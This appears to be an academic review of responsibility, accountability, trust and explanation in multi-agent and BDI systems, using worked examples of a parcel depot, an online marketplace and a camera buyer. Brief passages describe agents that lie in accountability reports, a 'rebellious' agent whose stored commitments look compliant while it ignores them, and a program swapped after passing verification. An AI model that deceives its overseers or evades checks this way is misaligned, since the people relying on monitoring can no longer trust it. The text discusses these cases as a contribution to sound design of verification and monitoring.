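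This idealised picture assumes that acts along a link always succeed. In a real depot, a message can get lost, and a driver can have a duty to deliver but no van. An organisation that delegates a task may also have to provide the money, equipment or authority to do it.

### What the delegating agent keeps

The manager still has some responsibility for the delivery after assigning it to the driver. To describe what it keeps, Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, use two operators:

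- S(x, A): agent x is responsible for bringing about the state of affairs A.
- T(x, α): agent x is responsible for the performance of action α, whether or not x performs it personally.

One agent's responsibility can be the object of another's. S(x, T(y, α)) means that x is responsible for y's being responsible for α, which is how the logic represents delegation. Two conclusions follow from it:

- T(y, α), because in this logic an agent is responsible only for what is actually the case;
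- T(x, α), by an axiom based on the legal principle that whoever acts through another acts himself.

Delegation therefore adds a responsible agent without removing one. If the driver passes the job on to a cyclist, the same reasoning makes the manager, the driver and the cyclist all responsible. A manager that chose this driver for its reliability may not want the job passed on. Norman and Reed let the manager add a condition that the driver must see to the delivery and must not be responsible for anyone else taking it on. The driver still complies if someone else happens to have given the cyclist the same order.

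Some logicians reject the idea that one agent can be responsible for another's responsibility. In the logic of Belnap and Perloff, agents choose independently, so any choice by one is compatible with any choice by another. One agent can therefore never see to it that a different agent sees to something. This is a reasonable view of free choice, but it rules out delegation, which organisations depend on.

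If agents are responsible only for what is actually the case, then, oddly, nobody was responsible in this sense for the parcel's delivery, not even the driver, because the parcel never arrived. Norman and Reed represent the driver's unfinished task separately, as a social commitment that the manager's order creates. Their responsibility operators are better suited to crediting an agent with something it has done than to assigning it a task.

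They can also describe responsibility for something bad, but it is harder to say how far that responsibility extends. In one example, a consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and kills his family. We could conclude that the consultant is responsible for making the killing possible, or that the consultant may come to be responsible for the killing itself. Norman and Reed think the first, weaker conclusion fits most legal systems. It could support a charge of negligence, depending on what the consultant could foresee, while the stronger one would support a much more serious charge.

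An order can also go to a group. Suppose Alice and John hear that one of them must prepare a presentation, and neither does. If the order means only "Alice is responsible or John is", each can say the other was responsible. Norman and Reed propose a stronger reading, on which Alice and John are each responsible for making sure that at least one of them prepares the presentation. Each then has to find out what the other is doing. The same reading applies to larger teams. If two of three colleagues must attend a meeting and one falls ill, the other two can work out that they both have to go.

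### Measuring responsibility

When many agents contribute to an outcome, it may seem wrong to call each of them fully responsible. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure. If an agent's act is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If the act isn't a cause, the degree is 0.

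Suppose eleven people vote and the majority wins.

- The winner gets all 11 votes. One voter's choice makes no difference as things stand. If five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and this voter could have reversed it. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.
- The winner gets 6 votes to 5. Any of the six could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

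These degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so an organisation could not use them directly to divide a fine.

The measure assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has degree of blame 1/10.

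If the loader thinks that one label in fifty is wrong (an invented figure), and that a wrong label means a failed delivery, its degree of blame is 0.02. But Chockler and Halpern note that a court might ask what an agent *should* have known, for example when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger. If the loader's role required it to check the list of corrections, it should have known that the label was wrong, and by this standard its degree of blame would be 1. Roles are useful here because they can specify what their holders ought to find out.

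There is some evidence that the measure matches how people judge responsibility, though people may judge it badly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The measure was better at predicting how participants attributed responsibility to individuals than either a simple test of whether each player had made the difference or a model based on how far off each player's count was.

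One objection is that the result depends on how someone models the events. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who throws, Suzy's throw becomes decisive once we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hits, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's throw is then decisive without any change, and her degree is 1. If we rule out cases where Billy throws and misses, because he has perfect aim, her degree returns to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern present these results themselves and regard the choice of which cases to allow as part of the model. An investigator who wanted to blame Suzy would therefore have some freedom to choose a model that gives her a higher degree.

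The measure also leaves out duties. Suppose a visiting driver had noticed the wrong label too and said nothing. Either the visitor or the clerk could have prevented the failure by speaking, so it depended on each one's silence. Both therefore have degree 1, although only the clerk had a duty to speak. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, which moral judgements require. For a role holder, we would also have to add what the role demanded.

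### Planning with responsibility in mind

An agent can store a task in its memory like any other obligation. Whether it caused something depends on what happened and what would have happened had it acted differently, not on what is in its memory. If the clerk deleted every record of Friday, it would still have caused the failure. Blame depends partly on the agent's internal state, specifically what it knew at the time.

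Although responsibility for an outcome isn't itself an internal state, an agent can predict it and use the prediction to choose a plan. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, describe how. They distinguish three ways of being causally responsible for an outcome:

- active: the agent acts in a way that guarantees the outcome;
- passive: the agent allows the outcome, although it could have avoided it given what everyone else did;
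- contributive: the agent belongs to a group whose actions together bring the outcome about.

Each has a stronger version, called agentive, in which the agent also knew that its actions would, or in some cases might, contribute to the outcome. Parker and colleagues consider this knowledge necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

Their example is a self-driving car approaching a junction. It knows that another car is nearby but not whether that car has already crossed. Each car can move or wait, and they collide if neither has crossed and both move at once. If that happens, neither car is actively responsible, because each car's move would have been harmless if the other had waited. Both are passively responsible, because either could have prevented the collision by waiting. Both are also contributively responsible, because their moves together caused it. A car that plans ahead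 can work out that moving might make it responsible for a collision and that waiting can't.

This car could reach the same decision just by avoiding danger. Anticipating responsibility is more useful when no agent can prevent a bad outcome alone. Suppose a parcel has to travel by van and then by bicycle, and the two couriers can't communicate. The table shows who is responsible if the parcel doesn't arrive.

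| Van courier | Bicycle courier | Result | Actively responsible | Passively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does its leg | does its leg | parcel arrives | nobody | nobody |
| does its leg | skips its leg | failure | bicycle | bicycle |
| skips its leg | does its leg | failure | van | van |
| skips its leg | skips its leg | failure | both | neither |

The last row shows why passive responsibility isn't enough on its own. When both couriers skip their legs, neither could have saved the delivery alone, but each guaranteed its failure by skipping a leg.

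The van courier can't be responsible for a failure in either sense if it does its leg, whatever the other courier does, but it will be if it skips its leg. The same holds for the bicycle courier. If both choose the plan with the least anticipated responsibility, the parcel arrives without their exchanging any messages, although neither could have ensured this alone. Parker and colleagues prove that agents can often coordinate this way.

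The method doesn't always work, because every plan available to an agent may carry a risk of passive responsibility. A plan is free of that risk only if it avoids the bad outcome whenever any of the agent's other plans would have. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane and will pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. Whichever side a car chooses, it might crash when the other side would have been safe, so the cars need a norm, such as "keep left".

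Parker and colleagues also assume that each agent knows what all the others can do, though not what they will do. Neither courier could rely on a partner that didn't mind being responsible, and an organisation might have to give that kind of agent another reason to comply, such as a sanction.

### Reporting and repairing a failure

If the depot records only that the driver missed its deadline, it still doesn't know what to do next. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues argue in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* that most models of multi-agent systems have no tools for handling abnormal situations, so the whole system usually fails when individual agents do. They want an organisation to collect feedback about failures and pass it to agents that can act on it.

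Many programming languages handle errors in a similar way. When a procedure can't finish, it raises an "exception", which goes to a part of the program written to deal with that kind of error. In an organisation, too, the agent that discovers a problem may not be the one that can solve it.

Here is how such a scheme could have worked at the depot:

1. When the driver takes on its role, it accepts a duty to deliver parcels and a duty to explain any failure to the manager.
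2. At 10:00 on Friday, the driver finds that the parcel isn't in van 3 and marks its goal as failed.
3. The organisation's software creates an obligation for the driver to give the manager an account by 10:15.
4. The driver reports that the parcel was missing when it opened the van. It doesn't know why.
5. The manager has a plan for missing parcels, which is to ask the loader for an account. The loader replies that the label listed van 7.
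6. The manager adopts a new goal of getting the parcel out of van 7 and sends that van to the customer.
7. The parcel arrives at 14:00. The manager asks the clerk why the loader never received the correction, and changes the procedure so that corrections go to the loader automatically.

The driver and the loader both had to give accounts, although neither was to blame. If giving an account counted as admitting fault, they would have had a reason to say as little as possible, and the manager might not have found the parcel in time.

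*Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) sets out a life cycle for accountability. It also describes typical patterns in how accountability changes an agent's goals and how the state of a goal affects accountability. Both happen at the depot. The driver's failed goal in step 2 leads to a duty to report, and the loader's account in step 5 leads the manager to adopt a new goal. The paper illustrates its proposal in JaCaMo, the platform that keeps an organisation's roles and obligations outside its agents.

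The comparison with exceptions is limited because a programming language raises an exception automatically, whereas an autonomous agent may stay silent or lie. The clerk has a motive to claim it sent the correction. A log of messages would help the manager check this claim, but no log would show whether the clerk had overlooked the mistake or decided that other work mattered more. The scheme also depends on the manager having a plan for responding to reports. Without one, the manager only learns about the failure sooner from the driver's report.

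### Can a program be responsible, or only people?

Every agent at the depot is a program, and a program can have a task, cause an outcome and give an account when asked for one. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) closely connects assigning responsibility to an AI system with identifying the individuals or elements that caused the outcome, and a program can be one of those elements. Some would say that only the people who built or use the program can be responsible for the lost parcel, but much of this disagreement is about blame.

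One argument for blaming only people is that the clerk did what its design led it to do. If it put other work ahead of corrections, a programmer probably set that priority or failed to test it. The clerk also has nothing of its own to lose. A fine would come out of the shop's account, and deleting the program would hurt only those who wanted to use it. The principle that whoever acts through another acts himself also supports this view, since the shop acted through its programs.

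People sometimes can't foresee what an autonomous program will do, so it may be hard to find anyone who knew enough to deserve the blame. Requiring a person to supervise the program doesn't necessarily help, because the supervisor may take the blame for a system they barely understood and could hardly control.

Defenders of responsible programs can also point to companies. Many legal systems hold a company liable in its own right, even though it has no body or feelings and was designed by people. Philosophers who accept this often argue that an organised group can understand moral reasons and act on them through its own procedures. If a program could do the same, it would be hard to deny that it can be responsible merely because it is made of code. But a company's procedures are carried out by people who can understand such reasons, and the clerk has no equivalent. It has a rule about corrections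 and a priority for that rule, but it can't assess whether the priority is fair to the customer.

Even critics of blaming companies can accept that a company's responsibility need not remove its members' responsibility. The same should hold for programs and the people who make and use them. If the shop traced the failure to the clerk, it would still owe the customer a parcel, and the programmer who set the clerk's priorities would still have to explain them.

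## Do explicit obligations and commitments make an agent easier to trust?

A customer can ask who was responsible if her parcel never arrives, but she has to decide whether to order before she knows if it will. A buyer's program in an online marketplace also has to decide whether to order from a seller it has never dealt with.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, analyse trust as a set of beliefs about the other party and its circumstances, and think any estimate of the risk has to come from those beliefs. For example, a father who wonders whether a boy will see his daughter home safely asks his son what the boy is like, rather than asking for a probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagree with the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that in commerce, deciding whether to rely on someone is only a calculation of risk, and that the word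 "trust" adds nothing to it.

### Trust as a set of beliefs

On this account, an agent that relies on another needs to believe that the other is competent to do the task, that it is willing (it has decided to do it), and that it will persist instead of changing its mind. It also needs to believe that circumstances will allow the other to succeed. Castelfranchi and Falcone combine these beliefs into a degree of trust:

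trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how sure the truster is of that belief.

Suppose a buyer is certain that one seller intends to send a camera and won't back out, but only 60 per cent sure that this seller can pack it safely. The buyer is certain that a second seller can pack the camera safely, but only 60 per cent sure that this one will keep to the deal if someone offers more. If the buyer has no other doubts, its trust in each seller is 0.6, and that number alone doesn't show the reason for the doubt. A penalty for backing out might raise the buyer's trust in the second seller, but not in the first, which needs better packaging.

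Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which they often aren't. If a seller accepts orders only for goods it can pack, and the buyer is 80 per cent sure that the seller can pack this camera, then the chance that the seller both can and intends to pack it is also 80 per cent, but the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In a BDI agent, each belief concerns a different part of the stored state.

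| What the buyer needs to believe | Stored state that bears on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The seller is able to deliver | its plans, and its beliefs about its own capabilities | whether the plans work and the beliefs are true |
| It intends to deliver | its obligation or commitment, and the rule that turns this into a goal | whether another goal takes priority |
| It will persist | its strategy for dropping intentions | whether a false belief will make it give up |
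| It will have the opportunity | its other commitments for the same period | stock, couriers and everything else outside the program |

A stored obligation therefore mainly affects an agent's willingness, and only if some rule in the program acts on it. A buyer can rarely inspect the obligation or the rule. But someone with access to the code might prove properties of it, the marketplace might test the program before letting it act as a seller, or the buyer might check the seller's record.

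### Proving what an agent will choose

Model checking automatically tests whether a logical property holds in every possible run of a system. Engineers often apply it to a simplified model, but some tools check the actual program. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI agents. It runs the agent's code on a special virtual machine that can return to any point where the run could have gone differently and try the other branch.

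Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use AJPF to check properties that mention an agent's beliefs and intentions. One of their examples concerns a robot that searches collapsed buildings:

B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes (B) it has found a trapped person, then eventually (◇) it either believes that the person is free or intends (I) to free them.

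The check takes three steps:

1. The researchers work out from the program which reports from its sensors could affect it.
2. The model checker supplies every possible combination of those reports.
3. It follows each resulting run and looks for one in which the property fails.

Such a check grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no reports can combine in 1,024 ways at one moment and in over a million ways across two moments. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach creates many states, and that checking a program is usually much slower than checking a model of it. To limit the work, they check one agent at a time and combine the results by logical deduction.

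The proof covers the robot's choices but not their effects. An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They argue that nobody can model a disaster area completely, so a proof about what will happen there would depend on assumptions hidden in the model. Their guarantee avoids those assumptions but is weaker. If a faulty sensor reports that a trapped person is free, the robot can leave them under the rubble and still satisfy the property.

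The choice of property matters too. In AJPF, an agent intends something once it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. A robot that selected a rescue plan and dropped it a moment later would satisfy the formula above. To check that the intention persists, the researchers would need another property, for example that the robot keeps its intention until it believes the person is free.

Engineers can use the same method on one part of a larger machine. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) treats the decision-making agent as one component with a contract, and uses AJPF to check that the agent's program meets the contract's guarantees. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF partly because it checks the agent's actual code before it runs, so the checking doesn't slow the agent in operation.

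None of these properties refers to an obligation. *Model Checking AORTA* (Jensen, 2015) extended AJPF to agents that store their roles and obligations. AORTA is a component that a programmer can add to an agent so that it can reason about an organisation's rules. In the paper's example, Bob has the role of borrower in a library, and his agent stores a conditional obligation to return any book he borrows. When he borrows *1984*, AORTA activates an obligation to return it by a deadline, and stores a violation if the deadline passes first. Because the property language can now refer to these entries, a designer could get direct evidence of willingness by checking that whenever Bob's agent has an active obligation, it eventually intends to fulfil it.

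However, AORTA checks the agent's own mental state to decide whether an obligation has been met, so the entries can be wrong. If Bob's agent wrongly believes that the book is back on the shelf, it stores no violation. A proof that the agent never stores a violation would therefore not assure the library that its books are returned.

### Checking an agent when it takes on a role

*Type Checking for Protocol Role Enactments via Commitments* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) proposes a lighter test, of competence alone. Many programming languages check "types" to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a name. In this proposal, each of an agent's behaviours has a type, which specifies the commitments the behaviour moves forward and the event that moves them. To take on a role, an agent declares its behaviours, and the software that manages the interaction compares them with the commitments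 the role may involve.

In one of their examples, a merchant may acquire two commitments:

- if the customer books the goods, the merchant will procure and then pack them;
- if the customer pays, the merchant will pack and then deliver them.

A program with behaviours for procuring, packing and delivering can fulfil both. If it had no behaviour for delivering, the system would refuse it the role. Being able to do part of a procedure isn't enough either. Suppose a role's commitment allows the holder either to pack an item and mail it, or to give it to a shipper and send the customer the tracking number. A program that can pack items and hand them to a shipper, but can't mail them or send tracking numbers, can't complete either procedure.

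The test also covers commitments that others make to the agent. The merchant must be able either to bring about the condition of such a commitment or to release the debtor. Baldoni and colleagues include this requirement because a program that can do neither suggests that its programmer overlooked the commitment. They don't think creditors have to take up every offer.

The system runs the test when an agent adopts a role because agents gain and lose abilities. An earlier test might exclude an agent that was about to gain an ability it needed, though an agent can still lose an ability after it passes.

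Like the Gatekeeper in Blocks World for Teams, the system relies on what the applicant declares. In the implementation that Baldoni and colleagues describe, the programmer labels each behaviour with a type, and the test checks only these labels. A behaviour labelled "deliver" that did nothing would pass. Owners benefit because they don't have to reveal how their programs work, but the test catches honest mistakes and not fraud.

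Baldoni and colleagues also require that any two commitments in the protocol be compatible, and conclude that agents can always satisfy all of them, which doesn't follow. Suppose a merchant commits to pack a parcel before weighing it, to weigh it before labelling it, and to label it before packing it, and can do each of these things only once. It can keep any two of these commitments but not all three. The merchant has every ability it needs, so it would pass the test and then have to break a commitment. Designers could avoid this by checking all the commitments together.

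Even in a sound protocol, a merchant that is able to deliver can refuse to. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2019), in a summary with the same title, stress that the test leaves agents free to violate their commitments. They suggest adding accountability for agents that don't meet them.

### Keeping a record of commitments

A seller's past conduct is evidence of what it does as well as what it can do. Kalia, Zhang and Singh (2014), in *Estimating Trust from Agents' Interactions via Commitments*, estimate trust from the commitments an agent has kept and broken. In its simplest form, their estimate is the share of good experiences, so a seller that has satisfied a buyer in eight deals out of ten gets 0.8. People differ in how they react to a broken promise, so the full model gives each truster its own starting attitude and its own weights. Leaving out neutral experiences, which the model divides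 between good and bad, the formula is:

trust = (g + kept × k) / (g + b + kept × k + broken × v)

Here g and b are the truster's initial good and bad expectations, and k and v are the weights of a kept and a broken commitment. If all four are 1, a seller that has kept eight commitments and broken two gets 9/12, or 0.75. If a less forgiving buyer counts each broken commitment three times, the same seller gets 9/16, or about 0.56.

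To test the model, the researchers asked 30 computer science students to read emails and rate the trust between sender and recipient from 0 to 1. They chose 33 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, using a program that finds sentences in which people make, keep or break commitments. Kept and broken commitments were rare in the archive, so they wrote 28 more sentences. They then fitted the model to each student and compared its predictions with that student's ratings.

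The best version of the fitted model had a median error of 0.162, lower than any of the alternatives, including three that used the same fixed weights for everyone. But Kalia and colleagues report that the difference in average error was not statistically significant. The study also measured how much trust readers saw in other people's emails. A buyer wants to know whether people with high ratings go on to keep their word, and the study didn't test that.

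Later work by some of the same researchers uses different factors. *TRACE*, by Kalia, Murukannaiah and Singh, criticises methods that rely mainly on commitments and leave out risk and emotions.

Risk matters because a plain count treats all commitments alike. With all four values at 1, a seller that has kept 50 commitments worth 10 euros each scores 51/52, or 0.98. If it then takes 1,000 euros for a camera and sends nothing, its score falls only to 51/53, or 0.96. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for this risk by letting a truster refuse any deal whose possible loss is too large, however unlikely the loss seems.

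A count also doesn't show why commitments failed. A seller whose warehouse flooded and a seller that broke its commitment to take a better offer may have the same score, although a buyer should expect different things from them. Newcomers have no record, and Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, suggest judging unknown agents by the category they belong to. A buyer might trust a new courier because couriers in that marketplace are usually reliable, though this gives dishonest newcomers a reason to join a respected category.

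### A stored duty that changes nothing

Proofs and adoption tests both start from what is in the program, and an agent built by a stranger may store one thing and do another. It need not even be deceptive. Gaertner, Noriega and Sierra, in *Extending the BDI architecture with commitments*, designed an agent with a separate store for commitments. "Bridge rules" copy items between this store and the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. For a norm that an agent should intend to ship once it believes the buyer has paid, the process would go as follows:

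1. The agent comes to believe that the buyer has paid, and a bridge rule copies this belief into the commitment store.
2. The norm in the store applies, and the agent derives a commitment to intend to ship.
3. Another bridge rule copies the result into the agent's intentions.

Gaertner and colleagues mention that a "rebellious" agent may not intend everything it is committed to intending. A designer could produce one by removing the rule used in step 3. Its commitment store would look exactly like an obedient agent's, but the agent would ship nothing. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier design for norm-following agents, NoA, which labels forbidden actions without excluding them, so that an agent can deliberately break a norm when its norms conflict.

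Model checking can detect such differences because it runs the whole program. But a stranger could submit a compliant program for checking and then run one that violates its obligations. The marketplace can prevent this by running the approved program on its own machines, though many sellers would refuse to allow this.

### Is it enough to monitor public commitments?

Outsiders who can't verify what an agent believes or intends may not need to, because the marketplace can record the agent's public commitments and monitor what it does. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends this general kind of monitoring when nobody can prove in advance that an agent will behave correctly. The monitor observes the agent as it runs and intervenes when a violation is imminent.

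Such a monitor needs exact rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five general obligations for programs that act through a language model. One is that an agent must have approval before it does anything destructive, such as deleting data:

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time". The program MonPoly checks recorded actions against this formula without access to the agent's reasoning. In practice, the rule needs refining, for instance by tying each approval to a particular object and a limited period. Explicit rules also help with delegation. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) describes records of the obligations that agents pass to one another. A checker can use these records to find who is responsible for a decision and whether anyone has taken on an obligation beyond their authority.

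This is enough for many purposes. Explicit commitments define what counts as a breach, so a buyer can recognise one without knowing the seller's intentions, as Singh could when his friend didn't turn up. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, the buyer can manage with little knowledge of the seller because safer circumstances reduce the confidence the buyer needs in the seller. The circumstances are safer, for example, if the marketplace holds the payment until the camera arrives.

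Monitoring is better at stopping agents from taking forbidden actions than at making them meet their obligations. A monitor can block an unapproved deletion, but it can't make a seller ship a camera, and it may not detect a problem until the deadline passes. A refund would then compensate most buyers, but not one who needed the camera for a wedding that day. To judge beforehand whether the seller was likely to keep its commitment, she would have needed its track record or some knowledge of how it makes decisions.

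Monitoring also fails when nobody can see the breach. A conference can check whether a reviewing agent has delivered its review, but not whether the agent has passed the paper to its owner's competitors. If the conference runs the agent on its own machines, it can restrict what data leaves them, and might prove that the program never chooses to disclose a paper. If the owner runs the agent, the chair has to decide whether to trust the owner.

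## Can an agent's obligations and commitments explain what it did?

An agent may still surprise someone who trusts it, for example by turning down an offer that looked good. A BDI agent can often explain such a decision by citing the beliefs, goals and rules that produced it.

### From the action back to the role

Suppose a photography club lets its members' shopping agents buy equipment in its name. An agent that takes on the club's buyer role must decline any camera that costs more than 90 euros. One member has also given her agent its own rule to accept any suitable camera for up to 100 euros. While the agent is acting as the club's buyer, a seller offers it a camera for 95 euros. The agent declines, and its owner asks why.

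To answer her, the agent needs a log of what it did and how it decided:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | activated the buyer role, with the goal of getting a camera for the club |
| 10:05 | received an offer of a camera for 95 euros |
| 10:05 | found two applicable rules: decline above 90 euros (buyer role), accept up to 100 euros (own) |
| 10:05 | selected the buyer role's rule, because a role's rules come first |
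| 10:06 | declined the offer |

It then works backwards from the refusal:

1. The rule behind the refusal was to decline offers above 90 euros.
2. The seller's offer triggered this rule, and the agent's belief that the price was 95 euros met its condition.
3. The agent was pursuing the goal of getting a camera for the club.
4. The rule came from the buyer role.
5. It prevailed over the agent's own rule because the agent tries a role's rules first.

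Most people don't want the whole chain. The owner can see the price, but she doesn't know that the limit is the club's, so a good answer would be "I declined because, as the club's buyer, I can't pay more than 90 euros." If the agent told her only that 95 is more than 90, she might think that someone had changed her own limit. A programmer looking for a fault would also want the fifth step. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, by Yan, Burattini and colleagues, therefore proposes explanations at several levels, for engineers as well as end users. *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), adapts methods for debugging agent programs to answer questions from a robot's users.

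The agent can trace the rule to the role because it stores a role's rules separately. If the club had supplied the limit as a belief instead, the designer would have had to label that belief with its source.

### Why didn't the agent accept?

The owner probably wants to know why the agent declined *instead of accepting*. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, describe a method for answering such contrastive questions from a log. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner wonders why it didn't get one from the fridge. The method has four steps:

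1. Find the plan that the robot followed, which was to order beer if it was at the fridge and there was none inside.
2. Find a plan that includes the alternative. If there are several, choose the one whose conditions are most like those of the actual plan. Here it is to take a beer if the robot is at the fridge and there is one inside.
3. List the conditions that only the alternative plan required. The important one is that there was beer in the fridge.
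4. Search the log for the last event that made this condition false before the robot chose its plan. The robot had just noticed that the fridge was empty.

The answer leaves out everything the two plans have in common, such as the robot's being at the fridge.

Ex-Plan assumes that the alternative lost because one of its conditions was false, which isn't true of the club's buyer. The agent's own rule allowed it to accept a camera for 95 euros, and all of that rule's conditions held. The rule lost only because the role's rule took priority, so Ex-Plan would find no event to report. Davies and Esfandiari also assume that an agent's plans stay the same after it starts running, but an agent that adopts a role gains new rules. Their method would need to search for changes of role and priorities between rules, as well as false conditions.

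A conversation could also reveal what the owner is missing. In Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021), two participants start with their own versions of the beliefs, plans and events behind an action. They gradually reveal these to each other until they find a difference or conclude that they agree. The owner's version would contain no buyer role, and the conversation would reveal this, though she might have to ask several questions first.

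### Do people prefer beliefs or goals?

Two early studies tested which parts of a trace people find useful. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, recruited 20 people unfamiliar with the work of a leading firefighter. For each of 16 actions by a virtual firefighter, participants chose the most useful of four explanations. Each explanation gave either the goal directly above the action, the goal above that one, the belief that allowed the action, or what the agent would do next.

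In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010) used an easier task, making pancakes, and 30 people who knew how to do it. Three groups of ten rated explanations of 11 actions by a virtual cook on a scale from 1 to 5. The first group's explanations gave the goal above the action, the second group's gave the enabling belief, and the third group's gave the next step.

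In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues bring the results together and sort actions by how they relate to the goal above them.

| How the action serves its goal | Firefighting: chose the goal | Firefighting: chose the belief | Pancakes: usefulness of the goal | Pancakes: usefulness of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of several actions, all needed, in any order | 25% | 50% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
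| one of several needed in a fixed order | 43% | 34% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| one of several alternatives | 8% | 85% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| needed only under some condition | 2% | 97% | not tested | not tested |

The firefighting novices mostly preferred explanations that cited beliefs, while the cooks gave higher ratings to those that cited goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that a newcomer can guess an agent's goals more easily than its beliefs, and so learns more from the beliefs. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in whether participants chose between explanations or rated one kind, so the comparison can't show that expertise made the difference. Citing the next step as the explanation was useful mainly for actions that could come in any order, where it scored 3.4, the highest rating in the pancake study.

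In a third study, eight navy instructors wrote their own explanations of what characters did in a simulated fire aboard a ship. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and the rest contained two, and the researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal. The researchers recommend that an agent normally give both the belief and the goal directly above the action. If the action is one of several alternatives, they recommend giving the next goal up, because "I'm cycling to the shop because I want to go to the shop" is less informative than "because I want to buy ingredients".

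Even the best single-element explanations received only middling ratings for usefulness, scoring 3.4, 3.0 and 2.9 for the three types of action on a scale from 1 to 5. Harbers and colleagues describe these scores as above the average of 2.5, but the midpoint of the scale is 3.

The firefighting characters had roles, but participants chose only between explanations that gave beliefs and goals, so they never compared "because I believe there is a fire" with "because, as the officer in charge, I have to report it".

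### Adding what the agent prefers

Beliefs and goals often don't explain why an agent chose one way of achieving its goal over another. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2021), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, add "valuings", a term from the psychologist Bertram Malle for what someone likes or dislikes about an action or its outcome. In their example, Jo is visiting a university and wants coffee. He can get a poor free cup from the kitchen, a good free one from Ann's office, or an excellent but expensive one from a shop. If he goes to the shop, the answer combines three parts:

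- the condition that allowed his choice (he had money);
- the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was out);
- his preference over the options that remained (the shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's).

The program's explanation can also include the goal, an option Jo tried without success, and links between steps, such as paying in order to get the coffee.

The researchers recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk and divided them into three groups, each reading about a different choice of coffee. Participants ranked five explanations. They preferred the one that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that made a specific comparison, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop". They ranked both above an explanation that gave the goal and the enabling belief, the kind Harbers had proposed.

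A second survey, reported by Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, concerned a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. Participants again ranked five explanations, and the most popular gave beliefs and valuings: no bicycle was available, the user had money, and the bus was the fastest option, which the assistant believed mattered most to her. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Including a link cut the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have objected to its length. By these figures, the best explanation would contain a valuing, a belief and a desire but no link, though none of the five had this combination.

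It is less certain that explanations help at all. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) found some evidence that people prefer contrastive answers and that these answers led to more trust. The contrastive answers were also much shorter. But explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

Of these elements, valuings are the most similar to obligations, since both can explain why an agent rejected an option open to it. But the club's buyer might value the 95-euro camera above any other and still decline it because of an obligation. If it reported that it "preferred" to decline, its owner might try to change its preferences, when she needs to talk to the club instead.

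### Working out a thief's goals

An observer who can't see an agent's log has to infer its goals from its actions. *Explaining and Predicting the Behavior of BDI-Based Agents in Role-Playing Games* (Sindlar, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) shows how knowing an agent's role makes this easier. Its example is a computer game in which each character's role is visible.

In their example, a thief in a shop walks towards a cabinet. His role has four rules:

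- to get an item he wants, if the owner is distracted and the item is in a cabinet, he goes to the cabinet, opens it, steals the item and closes it;
- to get the item, if the owner is not distracted, he goes to her and distracts her;
- to explore the shop, he goes to each cabinet in turn and inspects it;
- to make sure he is safe, if nobody is nearby, he double-checks.

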